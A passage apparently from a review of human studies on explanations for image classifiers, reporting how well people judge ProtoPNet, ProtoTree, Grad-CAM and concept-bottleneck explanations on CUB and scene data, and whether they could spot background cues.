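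| Explanation on CUB | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right choice among four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| Heat map (Grad-CAM) | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |

The last column covers only photographs that the network classified correctly, and guessing would give 25%.

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions that came with an explanation. Their ratings of how alike two patches looked also differed from the networks' similarity scores. For ProtoTree, the correlation between the two was only 0.06.

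The results of Kim, Meister and colleagues suggest that people tend to accept an explanation that looks reasonable, and a patch of sea matched with another patch of sea would probably look reasonable to most people. But the study did not test whether people would object to a prototype of open sea, because it did not select networks that relied on the background or ask participants about scenery.

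*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the study's simplified display for hiding the activation values and sorting prototypes by class, which doesn't match the way many of these networks reach a decision. Without those values, participants couldn't tell whether a sky prototype decided the answer or contributed almost nothing. Tomczyk and colleagues adapted the same two tasks for a pilot study in which 33 people compared IsoPartFormer's explanations with those of three other methods on CUB. Like the earlier study, the pilot tested whether people can judge predictions, not whether they can find a cue.

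People may miss a cue in a long list of concepts. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, asked 100 people to mark which concepts were present in photographs of buildings, streets and rooms. An explanation next to each photograph converted these marks into scores for four classes, and participants then guessed the network's prediction.

| Concepts in the list | Present concepts that people recognised | Median time per picture | Network's answer, using people's marks |
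|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |

Another 25 people saw ten example pictures per class instead of concepts. They were right 60.0% of the time and needed only 11.6 seconds. When participants could choose the length of the list, 82% wanted 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% wanted 64. The usual bottleneck for CUB has 112 concepts. The experiment included no birds and no planted cue, so it measures how well people can use a list of concepts, not whether they would notice a suspicious concept. If people overlook more than 40% of the visible concepts in a list of 32, they may also miss a single entry for "reeds" among a hundred.

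Ramaswamy and colleagues also show how a cue can appear on a list by accident. They explained the same scene classifier using two collections of labelled photographs. For the class "corn field", the leading concepts were "field", "plant", "sky" and "streetlight" with one collection, and "tire", "sky", "dog", "water" and "signboard" with the other. A reader of the second list might suspect that the network uses water to recognise corn fields, but the difference between the lists came from the photographs. The researchers recommend using pictures similar to those in the training set.

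In one of their experiments on CUB, the typical attribute was far harder to learn than the typical species. The median score was 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species, on a measure of precision adjusted for how common each label is. This makes it less plausible that a network first recognises the attributes and then uses them to identify the species. However, the comparison may exaggerate the gap, because the species scores came from a fully trained network and the attribute scores came from a simple classifier on top of a general-purpose network.

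In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested a much shorter list. In their bird study, 342 people each classified ten CUB photographs as Le Conte's Sparrow or Savannah Sparrow. A bottleneck with six concepts, including "striped chest" and "white throat", helped some of them. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right about eight of the ten.

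| Help from the model | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| Predicted species only | 79% |
| Species and concepts | 82% |
| Species and concepts that people could change | 83% |

Both groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without help, but not significantly better than people who saw only the predicted species. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Leaving them out raised the group's accuracy to 86%, and its advantage over the species-only group then narrowly reached significance, but the people who chose to interact may also have been more motivated.

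Participants changed 33% of the concepts the model got wrong and only 5% of those it got right. They could therefore often recognise a mistake about visible plumage, although they left two thirds of the mistakes unchanged. Conditions were favourable, since Bogani and colleagues had chosen photographs that clearly showed all six features and had checked the labels by hand.

This study didn't test whether participants could detect a background cue either, and they had little chance to find one because all six concepts describe the bird. The grass behind a sparrow could have affected the answer only through a concept labelled as a feature of the bird, such as "striped chest".
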